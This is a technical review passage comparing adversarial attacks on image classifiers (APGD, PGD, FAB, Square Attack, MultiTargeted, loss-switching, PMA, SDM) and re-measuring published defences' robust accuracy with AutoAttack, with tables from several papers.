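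Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the same budget, using three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. They report that APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This is a demanding test for APGD, since an evaluator would have to run all six versions of PGD to know which was best.

Two of the 32 cross-entropy results counted as wins for APGD are ties to two decimal places. APGD wins 27 of the other 30 by less than a point. It loses on 11 networks, by less than 0.1 points on five and by 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six. Its main benefit is thus that it usually matches a well-chosen step size without anyone having to choose one.

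Doldo and colleagues dispute even this, and claim that plain PGD is often the stronger attack. In their tests with cross-entropy, APGD left accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than PGD on four of seven networks. One of the four, by Carmon and co-authors, also appears in Croce and Hein's comparison. The two papers nearly agree on this network's accuracy under plain PGD (62.02% and 61.86%). Under APGD, however, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% and Croce and Hein report 61.47%, with the same loss, ball and budget of 500 iterations. The claim deserves little weight until someone explains that difference.

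### A network on which loss and step size interact

Wang and Zhang's second network shows why the loss and the optimiser cannot be judged separately. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for the network's robust accuracy in the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255.

| Loss | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | PGD with momentum, step 2ε | APGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% |
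| Margin | 66.49% | 65.86% | 56.71% | 63.53% | 63.8% |
| DLR | 54.84% | 49.01% | 35.15% | 36.05% | 36.58% |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers accuracy by 14.8 points at a step of ε/10 and by 25.9 points at 2ε. Raising the step from ε/10 to 2ε lowers accuracy by 8.6 points under cross-entropy and 19.7 under DLR. If the two effects were additive, making both changes would reduce accuracy to about 46%, but it falls to 35.15%. The effect of momentum also depends on the loss. At a step of 2ε, it weakens the cross-entropy attack by 6.7 points and the DLR attack by only 0.9.

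On Wang and Zhang's first network, the step size changes which loss looks strongest. With plain PGD and a step size of ε/10, the margin loss is strongest (59.93%), and DLR (61.40%) is barely better than cross-entropy (61.92%). With a step size of 2ε, DLR is strongest (38.23%), followed by the margin loss (52.56%) and cross-entropy (54.96%).

Croce and Hein suggest that, on defences like these, PGD with a step of 2ε works as an "informed random search". This reading fits a loss surface with many small peaks, where a short step climbs the nearest peak and stays there. A step of 2ε jumps from corner to corner, and with 100 iterations and five restarts it can test up to 500 corners. Momentum shortens some of those jumps, which may be why it hurts here. For example, a coordinate that has been resting at ε moves only to −0.5ε when the gradient changes sign.

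On a smoother loss surface, the gradient is more reliable and large steps overshoot the maximum. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and co-authors, raising the step size in plain PGD on cross-entropy from ε/4 to 2ε raises the measured accuracy from 44.83% to 46.46%. The attack weakens more on two other defences, with accuracy rising from 1.89% to 9.67% for the network of Chan and co-authors and from 5.96% to 17.23% for one by Pang and co-authors. Large steps therefore do not always work against unusual defences.

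Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, keep the search within limits by using a general-purpose solver for constrained problems instead of PGD's projected steps. They too find that different combinations of loss, perturbation model and optimiser produce perturbations with distinct patterns.

### Random restarts and logit pairing

If one random start succeeds with probability q, then at least one of r independent starts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^r$. For q = 0.001, this probability is 0.5% with five starts, 9.5% with 100 and more than 99.99% with 10,000. Restarts are therefore nearly useless when q is close to 0 or 1, but decisive in between if the attacker can run enough of them.

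Logit pairing is the standard example of a defence in that middle range. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to paired images, which in the adversarial version are a clean image and its adversarial counterpart. They reported that this version raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that need less computation: clean logit pairing, which pairs unperturbed images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

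Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They retrained the networks for the two methods that need less compute, because the inventors had not released any. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images in the L∞ ball with ε = 0.3.

| Training | 40 steps of ε/30, one start | 200 steps of 0.65ε, one start | 200 steps of 0.65ε, 10,000 starts |
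| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first drop comes from a larger step and more iterations together, so these figures do not separate their effects. Restarts alone cause the second drop, which is 34 points for logit squeezing and 4.7 for adversarial training. Even 4.7 points is larger than most of the differences between losses on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial logit pairing kept most of its accuracy on MNIST, but a network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6% accuracy under a targeted attack with larger steps, more iterations and 100 starts.

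Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final cross-entropy of all 10,000 runs on individual images. With clean logit pairing, the final loss varied widely on some images, and PGD reached a high loss only from a good starting point. Mądry and colleagues had found nearly equal final losses from 100,000 starts on a handful of images, so whether PGD's final losses agree evidently depends on the network.

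Restarts achieved much less on the networks that Doldo and colleagues tested. They kept the total at 500 iterations and restarted the attack from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single start, although the budget allowed about a dozen starts on some networks.

The starting points may also be less varied than they seem. When APGD takes its first step of 2ε in an L∞ ball, every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves to its limit, so random starts whose gradients have the same signs reach the same corner. The momentum term in the next step still depends on the starting point, but the runs lose some of their initial variety. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) credits Tashiro with a more effective way to generate diverse starts. An attacker can also start from the end point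 of an attack on another loss.

### FAB: aiming at the nearest boundary

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, has no step size and does not climb a loss. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the classifier near the current point by a linear one, for which the distance to each decision boundary has a formula. For a rival class j, the distance is

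$$\frac{|z_j - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y\|_q}$$

where q = 1 for an L∞ attack and q = 2 for an L2 attack. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the rival class with the nearest approximate boundary.
2. Find the closest points on that boundary to the current point and to the original image, within the valid pixel range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly. The weight on the second point keeps the search near the original image.
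4. If the new point is adversarial, record it if it is the closest so far, then shrink the perturbation by 10% and continue.

A short search between the best adversarial point and the original image then reduces the distance further.

The nearest boundary is not always the leading rival's. In Example B, the leading rival trails the true class by 0.5 and gains 0.3 per unit of movement, so its boundary is 1.67 away, outside the allowed range. The other rival trails by 1 but gains 1.5 per unit, so its boundary is only 0.67 away. FAB moves towards the closer boundary and succeeds, while the margin and DLR attacks fail from the same start. In Example A, FAB moves towards the single strong rival, 0.83 away, and succeeds where cross-entropy fails.

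Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator of the fraction equally, so FAB takes the same path. But FAB relies on a linear approximation, which is useless if the classifier's output jumps between neighbouring points.

### Square Attack: random search without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the classifier's scores. Its L∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel in a stripe shifted by ε or −ε. It then picks a random square in the image and, for each colour channel, shifts the whole square to +ε or −ε from the original. It keeps the change only if the margin loss improves.

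The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as the steps do in APGD. In AutoAttack's settings for a 32 by 32 image, the side falls from 29 pixels to 4 over 5,000 queries. Every point the attack tries is a corner of the hypercube, unless clipping to the valid pixel range moves it. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose corners because successful L∞ perturbations usually have nearly all their values at ±ε.

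Square Attack uses the margin loss, so it differs from APGD on the same loss only in its search method and budget. FAB also uses a different objective. The table gives robust accuracy from Croce and Hein's evaluation, accurate to about a tenth of a point. APGD and FAB had five restarts, and Square Attack had one run.

| Network | APGD on the margin loss | FAB | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
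| Mądry and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 45.6% | 45.4% | 53.1% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 63.8% | 31.8% | 66.8% |
| Xiao and co-authors | 32.1% | 79.3% | 20.4% |
| Mądry and co-authors, MNIST | 89.3% | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Atzmon and co-authors, MNIST | 92.9% | 94.1% | 90.9% |

The network of Xiao and co-authors is discontinuous, so its gradients are a poor guide to the effect of a small change. FAB left its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unperturbed images, so it broke none of the images the network had classified correctly. Square Attack did far better there, but it was the weakest of the three attacks on Wang and Zhang's network. It failed more severely on the network of Chan and co-authors, leaving accuracy at 71.43%, while APGD on cross-entropy reduced it to about 2%. Searching without gradients avoids gradient masking but gives up useful information where gradients are reliable.

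### Searching outside the ball

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) lets the search go outside the ball. The attack tries several target classes in turn, for up to 150 iterations each. The step size α starts at ε/2 and halves every 30 iterations. During the first ten iterations of each block of 30, the current point may lie up to ε + α from the original image. The limit then returns to ε, apart from a single iteration when it tightens to ε − α. With ε = 8/255, the limits in the first block are 12/255, 8/255 and 4/255.

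The search leaves the ball, and the attack computes gradients at points that the threat model excludes. Before checking the prediction, the attack clips a copy of the current point to within ε. Only this copy can count as a success, while the search continues from the unclipped point. Every adversarial example it returns therefore lies in the original ball, and the robust accuracy measured with the attack is directly comparable with AutoAttack's. FAB is similar in that its path only has to stay within the valid pixel range, and its final perturbation counts only if it is no larger than ε.

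On 95 of 105 robust networks, the attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. The extra reduction is small, with a median of 0.09 percentage points and a maximum of 0.71 across the 50 networks for which Pan and colleagues list results.

They checked whether such small gains could be luck. Their attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed on a network by Cui and co-authors. They reran AutoAttack on these images with 100 random seeds, and it never broke ten of them, so the advantage is systematic for at least those ten.

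When Pan and colleagues also ran their attack with the search confined to the ball, robust accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points across six networks, which removed the attack's lead over AutoAttack on all six. Adding relaxation to the APGD part of AutoAttack had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 0.03 and 0.05 points on two networks.

The ablation does not measure compute, and much of the compute saved probably comes from changes other than leaving the ball. The new attack omits Square Attack, which alone accounts for 3,873 of AutoAttack's 5,344 forward passes per image on the network of Cui and co-authors. It also stops at the first success and, after the first run, restarts only on images that came close to being misclassified.

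## Attacks that try several targets or several losses

Attacks that use different losses can succeed on almost the same number of images but not on exactly the same images. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255. They ran 500 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy and 500 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin loss, within the same ball. The success rates were 56.55% and 56.28%, apparently counting images that the network already misclassified. But 1.84% of the test images were misclassified only under the cross-entropy attack and 1.57% only under the margin attack, so an attacker who ran both would have had a success rate of 58.1%.

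Several attacks exploit such differences, either by aiming separate runs at separate classes or by changing the loss in the middle of a run.

### One run for each wrong class

MultiTargeted, which Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the margin loss with a separate loss for each wrong class t:

$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

With ten classes, the attack runs PGD at least nine times, each time from a new random start and with a different target class t. Any wrong prediction counts as a success, so the attack as a whole is still untargeted. To save time, the attacker can target only the wrong classes with the highest logits.

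In Example B, where the leading rival can never overtake the true class, the run aimed at the leading rival fails. The run aimed at the trailing rival moves left from any starting point and succeeds. Gowal and colleagues prove that this works for every linear classifier, as long as the set of allowed inputs is convex:

1. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is a linear function of the input.
2. On a convex set, a linear function has no local maximum below its highest value, so gradient ascent reaches that value from any start.
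3. The margin is the largest of the K − 1 differences. Its maximum over the set is therefore the largest of their K − 1 maxima, and one of the runs finds it.

L∞ and L2 balls are convex, even after clipping to the valid pixel range. The margin lacks the property in step 2, because the larger of two linear functions can have a peak at each end of the ball. The proof requires linearity only inside the ball, but deep networks are at best roughly linear there, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

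The table shows robust accuracy on three networks with public leaderboards. The combined attack uses the nine differences as losses and adds the margin as a tenth.

| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined attack | Lowest over all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and co-authors, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |
| Mądry and co-authors, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
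| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

PGD and MultiTargeted computed the same number of gradients, up to 180,000 per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD's settings for each network by grid search but kept MultiTargeted's fixed, which makes MultiTargeted's lead on CIFAR-10 more convincing. More restarts hardly helped PGD on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted with one start per class did better than PGD with hundreds of starts.

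On MNIST, PGD was the stronger attack, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to curvature. They sampled the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around each of ten test images and found that the CIFAR-10 networks are almost linear inside the ball, while the MNIST networks are much less so. Of three MNIST networks, the smallest was the closest to linear, and it was the only one on which MultiTargeted was stronger for the same amount of computation (73.56% against 74.13%). Three networks are too few to establish the link, but the pattern is what one would expect from the proof.

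The choice of attack can also change how two defences compare. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks by Xie and co-authors, one of which has extra blocks meant to remove noise from its internal features. The network with these blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### The price of nine targets

In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein run 100 iterations of APGD on the targeted DLR loss for each of nine target classes. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet.

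Al-Najjar and Jelasity report in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN, April 2026) that untargeted DLR left a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and co-authors with 68.23% accuracy after 276 seconds. Targeted DLR lowered accuracy further, to 67.29%, but took 1,938 seconds, seven times as long.

The factor is below nine presumably because an image drops out once one target has succeeded. If so, the attack processes 92% of the test set for the first target and about 67% for each of the other eight, or 6.8 times the work of one run. The same calculation roughly predicts the other cases, from 5.1 times on Tiny ImageNet, where 31% of images withstand the attack, to 8.1 times in an L2 ball on CIFAR-10, where 84% do. Trying all the targets therefore multiplies the work most on the most robust networks.

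With this added computation, robust accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points on six networks in the L∞ ball and by 0.2 to 0.4 points on two in the L2 ball. On four further networks, Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran untargeted DLR with five restarts, which took 52% to 60% of the targeted attack's time but left accuracy 0.35 to 1.33 points higher than the targeted attack did.

### Changing the loss during a run

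Using different losses one after another in a single run is a way to combine them with less computation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) divided 100 PGD iterations into equal stages with different losses, and each stage started where the previous one ended. The step size stayed at ε/4, and every attack began at the original image so that random starts would not affect the comparison.

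On all 25 networks, cross-entropy followed by margin or DLR was stronger than either loss alone. Compared with the better of the two losses in each pair, cross-entropy and margin lowered accuracy on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks by a further 1.05 points on average, and cross-entropy and DLR by 1.39 points. Margin followed by DLR changed the result by at most 0.06 points. These two losses produce nearly the same steps near the decision boundary, so combining them adds little variety.

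Most of the gain on the CIFAR-10 networks comes from using two losses, and the rest comes from starting the second stage at the end point of the first. Antoniou and colleagues separated these effects by running each loss for 50 iterations from the original image and counting an image as broken if either run succeeded. The separate runs achieved 0.77 of the 1.05 points, and continuing from the end point added the other 0.28. Adding the two losses together with fixed weights worked less well than separate or consecutive runs on every one of these networks.

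Starting with cross-entropy was also better than finishing with it on all 15 networks, by 0.2 to 0.9 points for the pair with the margin loss. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy lowers the true class's score relative to many other classes before the attack focuses on one, while the margin loss targets one class from the start. Antoniou and colleagues also found that the distance between successive points in the search jumps when the loss changes, which suggests that the switch moves the search out of an area where it had settled.

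Their two-dimensional illustration is less helpful. It is meant to show the margin loss getting stuck where cross-entropy succeeds, but with the printed weights the nearest decision boundary is 0.50 from the starting point, beyond the attacker's limit of 0.4. The ball therefore contains no adversarial example, and the attack fails with any loss.

### Starting with one cross-entropy step

Al-Najjar and Jelasity change APGD much less. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy in APGD's initial phase and DLR in the main loop. For a network without randomness, the initial phase amounts to a single gradient, which sets the direction of the first step. That step ends at or near a corner of the L∞ ball, so cross-entropy in effect determines which corner DLR starts from. Variant B swaps the two losses.

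Variant A+ adds a few early steps that push the input away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, $z_t$. While the prediction is still correct, the loss for these steps is

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_y - a}$$

where a is the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Its numerator seems to reward a higher true logit. But $z_t$ is below a, so the fraction as a whole rises when $z_y$ falls, and also when a rises. The early steps therefore lower the true class and lift rivals behind the leader, which is much closer to what cross-entropy does than the name "targeted DLR" suggests.

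The table shows robust accuracy in the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Network | CE | DLR | CE, then DLR (A) | A+ | DLR, then CE (B) | Targeted DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 69.55% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 72.88% | 70.73% |
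| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 67.51% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 43.01% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, larger | 48.12% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 47.19% | 42.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 36.45% | 31.28% |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, all five untargeted attacks took 272 to 276 seconds. Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on every network except the SVHN network, where it was 0.7 points behind.

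Variant B is weaker than plain DLR everywhere, although Antoniou and colleagues found that even the wrong order of losses beat either loss alone. The results are compatible because Antoniou and colleagues gave each loss half the iterations, whereas Variant B uses DLR for one step and cross-entropy for the rest, which makes it essentially a cross-entropy attack with an unusual start.

Using cross-entropy for only the first of a hundred gradients can lower accuracy by a surprisingly large 0.6 to 1.1 points, and part of this effect may come from how APGD records its highest loss. APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far whenever it halves its step. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR stays at or below zero until the attack succeeds. If the program carries the first cross-entropy value over into the DLR phase, no later point can exceed it before the attack succeeds, and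 each halving returns the search to its starting point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not discuss this. Resetting the record after the first step would show how much of the gain comes from the direction of that step.

### Does cross-entropy suffer from having more classes?

In the table, cross-entropy trails targeted DLR by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, more than 5 on CIFAR-100 and more than 6 on Tiny ImageNet. An obvious explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient spreads its weight over all the wrong classes, so having more classes leaves less weight on the one that matters.

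Networks with more classes have larger gaps when the gap is measured as a share of the images that targeted DLR breaks. Cross-entropy misses 12% of those images on both CIFAR-10 networks, 13% on SVHN, 16% to 17% on CIFAR-100 and 18% on Tiny ImageNet. In percentage points, SVHN's gap of 4.25 is large for a network with only ten classes, but the attacks break more images on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, which leaves more room for a gap.

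This pattern does not continue to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Xie and colleagues attacked 11 ImageNet networks, and with plain PGD, cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on eight of them. On ten of the 11, cross-entropy missed only 8% to 15% of the images that AutoAttack broke, about the same as on CIFAR-10. The comparison is not controlled, because these networks have different architectures and were attacked with a smaller budget of 4/255, but it shows that the number of classes alone does not determine the gap.

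The gradient depends on how the probability is distributed among the classes, so having a thousand classes does no harm if two or three of them hold nearly all the probability that the true class has lost. Recording the most probable wrong class's share of that lost probability during an attack would test the explanation directly, but neither of these papers reports it.

### Imbalanced gradients

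*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma et al., 2020) gives a different explanation for why single losses fail. As Antoniou and colleagues describe it, the problem arises when the terms of a loss have gradients of very different sizes, so that one term alone determines the attack's direction. The margin loss has two such terms, the highest logit among the wrong classes and the negated logit of the true class.

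Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the rival's logit at a rate of 1 and the true logit at a rate of 10. Darkening the pixel then closes the gap between them at a rate of 9, so the attack darkens it, as it would if it ignored the rival. For a small step, this is the right choice. The imbalance between the two rates does harm only if the true logit's steep slope soon flattens or leads away from the decision boundary.

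Their remedy, margin decomposition, works in two stages:

1. Maximise one of the two terms alone, either the rival's logit or the negated true logit.
2. Continue from the end point with the full margin loss.
3. On the next restart, begin with the other term.

The step size falls from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve. The opening stage takes half of the iterations in the original version and 25 out of 100 in Xie and colleagues' version.

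Antoniou and colleagues doubt that margin decomposition works because it balances gradients. Their own attack switches between cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, which all contain several logits and should therefore suffer from gradient imbalance throughout. With the same step schedule, it still beat margin decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. They conclude that margin decomposition may work because it switches losses. They suspect the same of GAMA-PGD, which adds a second term to the margin loss and fades it out over the first quarter of the run.

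A later comparison reverses the ranking. Xie and colleagues ran both attacks for 100 iterations on 29 networks. Margin decomposition was stronger on 18, loss switching was stronger on 10, and the two tied on one. Ma also co-authored that paper, so each team found its own method ahead, mostly by a few tenths of a point or less. Neither comparison measured the sizes of the two gradients, so imbalance remains a possible cause, but these results don't directly support it.

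### Margins between probabilities

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) of Xie and colleagues takes over the stages and step schedule of margin decomposition but replaces the logits with probabilities. Its final stage maximises $p_r - p_y$, the probability margin. In the opening stage of a single run, it maximises $-p_y$. That is cross-entropy under another name, as far as a sign step is concerned, because

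$$\nabla(-p_y) = p_y \nabla \mathrm{CE}$$

and $p_y$ is positive. PMA therefore follows the same recipe as the successful switching attacks, with cross-entropy first and a loss that concentrates on the leading rival afterwards.

Xie and colleagues first tested the probability margin in plain PGD, without the two stages. It was stronger than cross-entropy, margin and DLR on all 29 networks, with the largest gains on ImageNet, where it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 points more than the ordinary margin. When both attacks use the two stages, which provide a better start and a decreasing step size, that average lead shrinks to 0.27 points.

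The complete attack, PMA, lowers accuracy almost as far as AutoAttack in a small fraction of the time. On 10,000 images and one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. Xie and colleagues recommend adding the targeted APGD attack to PMA. Together, the two attacks lowered accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points further than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks, in a quarter of the time. Of the 16 attacks the researchers paired with PMA, the targeted ones helped most, which suggests that a single switching run still fails on some images where a run aimed at the right target class would succeed.

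According to Al-Najjar and Jelasity, MOS-Attack (Guo et al., 2025) uses several losses at once and treats the attack as a multi-objective optimisation problem. Antoniou and colleagues got poor results with fixed weighted sums, but those results do not show how well such a method works, because a multi-objective optimiser need not keep the weights fixed.

### SDM

Liu and colleagues designed SDM, short for Sequential Difference Maximization, to avoid points where cross-entropy is high but the prediction is still correct. A run consists of several cycles, each with five stages. With a total of 500 iterations, there are four cycles and each stage has 25 steps. The opening stage maximises $-p_y$. Stage n, for n from 2 to 5, uses a ratio that, as long as the prediction is correct, comes to

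$$L^{(n)} = \frac{p_r - p_y}{p_r - p_{(n)}}$$

where $p_{(n)}$ is the nth-largest probability, and a constant of $10^{-10}$ keeps the denominator above zero.

Before the attack succeeds, one cycle of SDM runs through cross-entropy, the probability margin and three versions of DLR. In stage 2, the second-largest probability is that of the leading rival, so only the constant remains in the denominator and the sign step is the same as for the probability margin. In stage 3, the loss is −u/v, where u is $p_y - p_r$ and v is $p_r - p_{(3)}$. This loss rises and falls with −u/(u + v), which is the DLR formula applied to probabilities. Stages 4 and 5 replace the third class with the fourth and fifth.

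On CIFAR-10, averaged over four ways of training the same robust network, SDM's success rate was 54.3%, compared with 52.5% for the margin attack, 50.1% for APGD and 49.3% for PGD on cross-entropy. APGD probably used cross-entropy too, since its results are so close to PGD's. If so, most of the 4 to 5 point advantage that Liu and colleagues emphasise is the familiar difference between cross-entropy and margin on these networks. SDM's improvement over the margin attack is 1.8 points.

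SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Liu and colleagues do not compare SDM with the nine-target DLR attack on its own, which would be the most informative comparison. They also chose the number of cycles, stages and steps using the same datasets and some of the same networks as in the main comparison, which may make SDM look slightly better than it is.

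The next table shows how the success rates on one CIFAR-10 network change with the size of the L∞ ball.

| ε | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin attack | APGD | SDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 31.53% | 32.59% | 31.81% | 33.21% |
| 8/255 | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| 12/255 | 78.79% | 77.33% | 79.79% | 80.16% |
| 16/255 | 92.12% | 90.89% | 92.93% | 92.63% |

APGD overtakes SDM at 16/255 and stays ahead in larger balls, although Liu and colleagues write that SDM is the strongest attack at every budget. Cross-entropy also overtakes the margin loss as the ball grows. Both changes fit the bound on objective failure, because that failure can happen only while the largest margin in the ball is at most log(K − 1). A larger ball contains points with larger margins, so the point with the highest cross-entropy must be adversarial on more images, and attacks designed to correct cross-entropy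 have less to correct.

### The same two networks under ten attacks

Most of these papers test their own attack on their own selection of networks, but two CIFAR networks by Wang and co-authors appear both in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's comparison and in Xie and colleagues'. The table gives the two networks' robust accuracy in the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Iterations per image, at most | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tested by |
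| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, APGD | 100 | 70.28% | 44.06% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| DLR, APGD | 100 | 68.23% | 39.59% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| Probability margin, PGD | 100 | 68.10% | 39.47% | Xie and colleagues |
| MIFPE, PGD | 100 | 67.51% | 39.05% | Xie and colleagues |
| Loss switching, PGD | 100 | 67.46% | 39.07% | Xie and colleagues |
| Variant A+ | 100 | 67.44% | 38.94% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
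| Margin decomposition | 100 | 67.42% | 38.93% | Xie and colleagues |
| PMA | 100 | 67.33% | 38.92% | Xie and colleagues |
| Targeted DLR, APGD | 900 | 67.29% | 38.81% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus 5,000 Square Attack queries | 67.31% | 38.79% | Xie and colleagues |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR makes the largest difference, lowering accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. Switching losses or rescaling at every step lowers it by roughly another 0.5 to 0.8 points. The five best attacks with 100 iterations differ by at most 0.18 points on either network, and the strongest of them fools 4 fewer of the 10,000 images than targeted DLR on CIFAR-10 and 11 fewer on CIFAR-100.

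Such small differences are weak evidence of which attack is better. AutoAttack includes the targeted DLR attack, so in a single evaluation it cannot leave more images correctly classified than that attack does alone. Yet on CIFAR-10, the reported robust accuracy is 0.02 points higher under AutoAttack. Random starts or small software differences must account for this, and they could also account for part of PMA's lead of 0.01 to 0.09 points over margin decomposition. Neither paper reports how much its results vary between repeated runs.

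Attacks that agree on two conventional adversarially trained networks may disagree on others. Xie and colleagues pooled PMA with 16 other attacks and tested the pool on ten CIFAR-10 networks. On nine of them, the pool lowered accuracy by at most 0.18 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the tenth, a defence by Bai and colleagues that mixes the outputs of classifiers, the difference was 0.99 points.

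## Published defences measured again

Researchers who propose a defence usually report the robust accuracy they measured with their own attacks. Others can attack the same network in the same perturbation ball. If they measure a lower robust accuracy, the original figure was too high, but the comparison does not show why, because the new attack usually differs from the old one in several ways.

### AutoAttack on 49 networks

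Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the published one on 48 of them. The median difference was 3.9 percentage points, but the difference was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. The exception was a network by Qin and co-authors, which had a published robust accuracy of 52.81% and 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had tested it using a form of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

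Targeted DLR alone found robust accuracy below the published figure on 45 networks. Croce and Hein write that cross-entropy did so on 21, but their tables show 30. The comparison favours DLR with either count, because AutoAttack runs cross-entropy once and targeted DLR once for each of nine target classes. Croce and Hein also tested the losses separately, with five runs each, which allows a fairer count on the 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness.

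| Loss (APGD, 100 iterations per run) | Runs per image, at most | Networks with a result below the published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 26 of 43 |
| Cross-entropy | 5 | 29 of 43 |
| DLR, untargeted | 5 | 35 of 43 |
| DLR, targeted | 9 | 39 of 43 |

With the number of runs held at five, replacing cross-entropy with DLR adds six networks. Aiming at nine classes in turn adds another four.

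The losses differ more in their worst results. On one network by Pang and co-authors, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest such gap for targeted DLR was just under 12 points.

On MNIST, Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, left lower accuracy than targeted DLR on eight of the nine networks and tied on the ninth, where both reduced accuracy to zero. On a network by Jang and co-authors, for example, accuracy was 93.56% under targeted DLR and 88.00% under Square Attack.

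### k-winners-take-all

Targeted DLR fell furthest short on k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and co-authors. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the outputs (5, 3.01, 3.00, 1) become (5, 3.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change in the image raises the third output to 3.02, the result is (5, 0, 3.02, 0), and the next layer receives a very different input. The logits therefore jump as the image changes, and a gradient applies only to the small region between two jumps.

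Xiao and co-authors claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 39.99% with cross-entropy, 32.34% with targeted DLR and 20.44% with a single run of Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke the same defence on two other networks, with claimed accuracies of 13.1% and 50.0%. Their study covers thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger ones for all thirteen.

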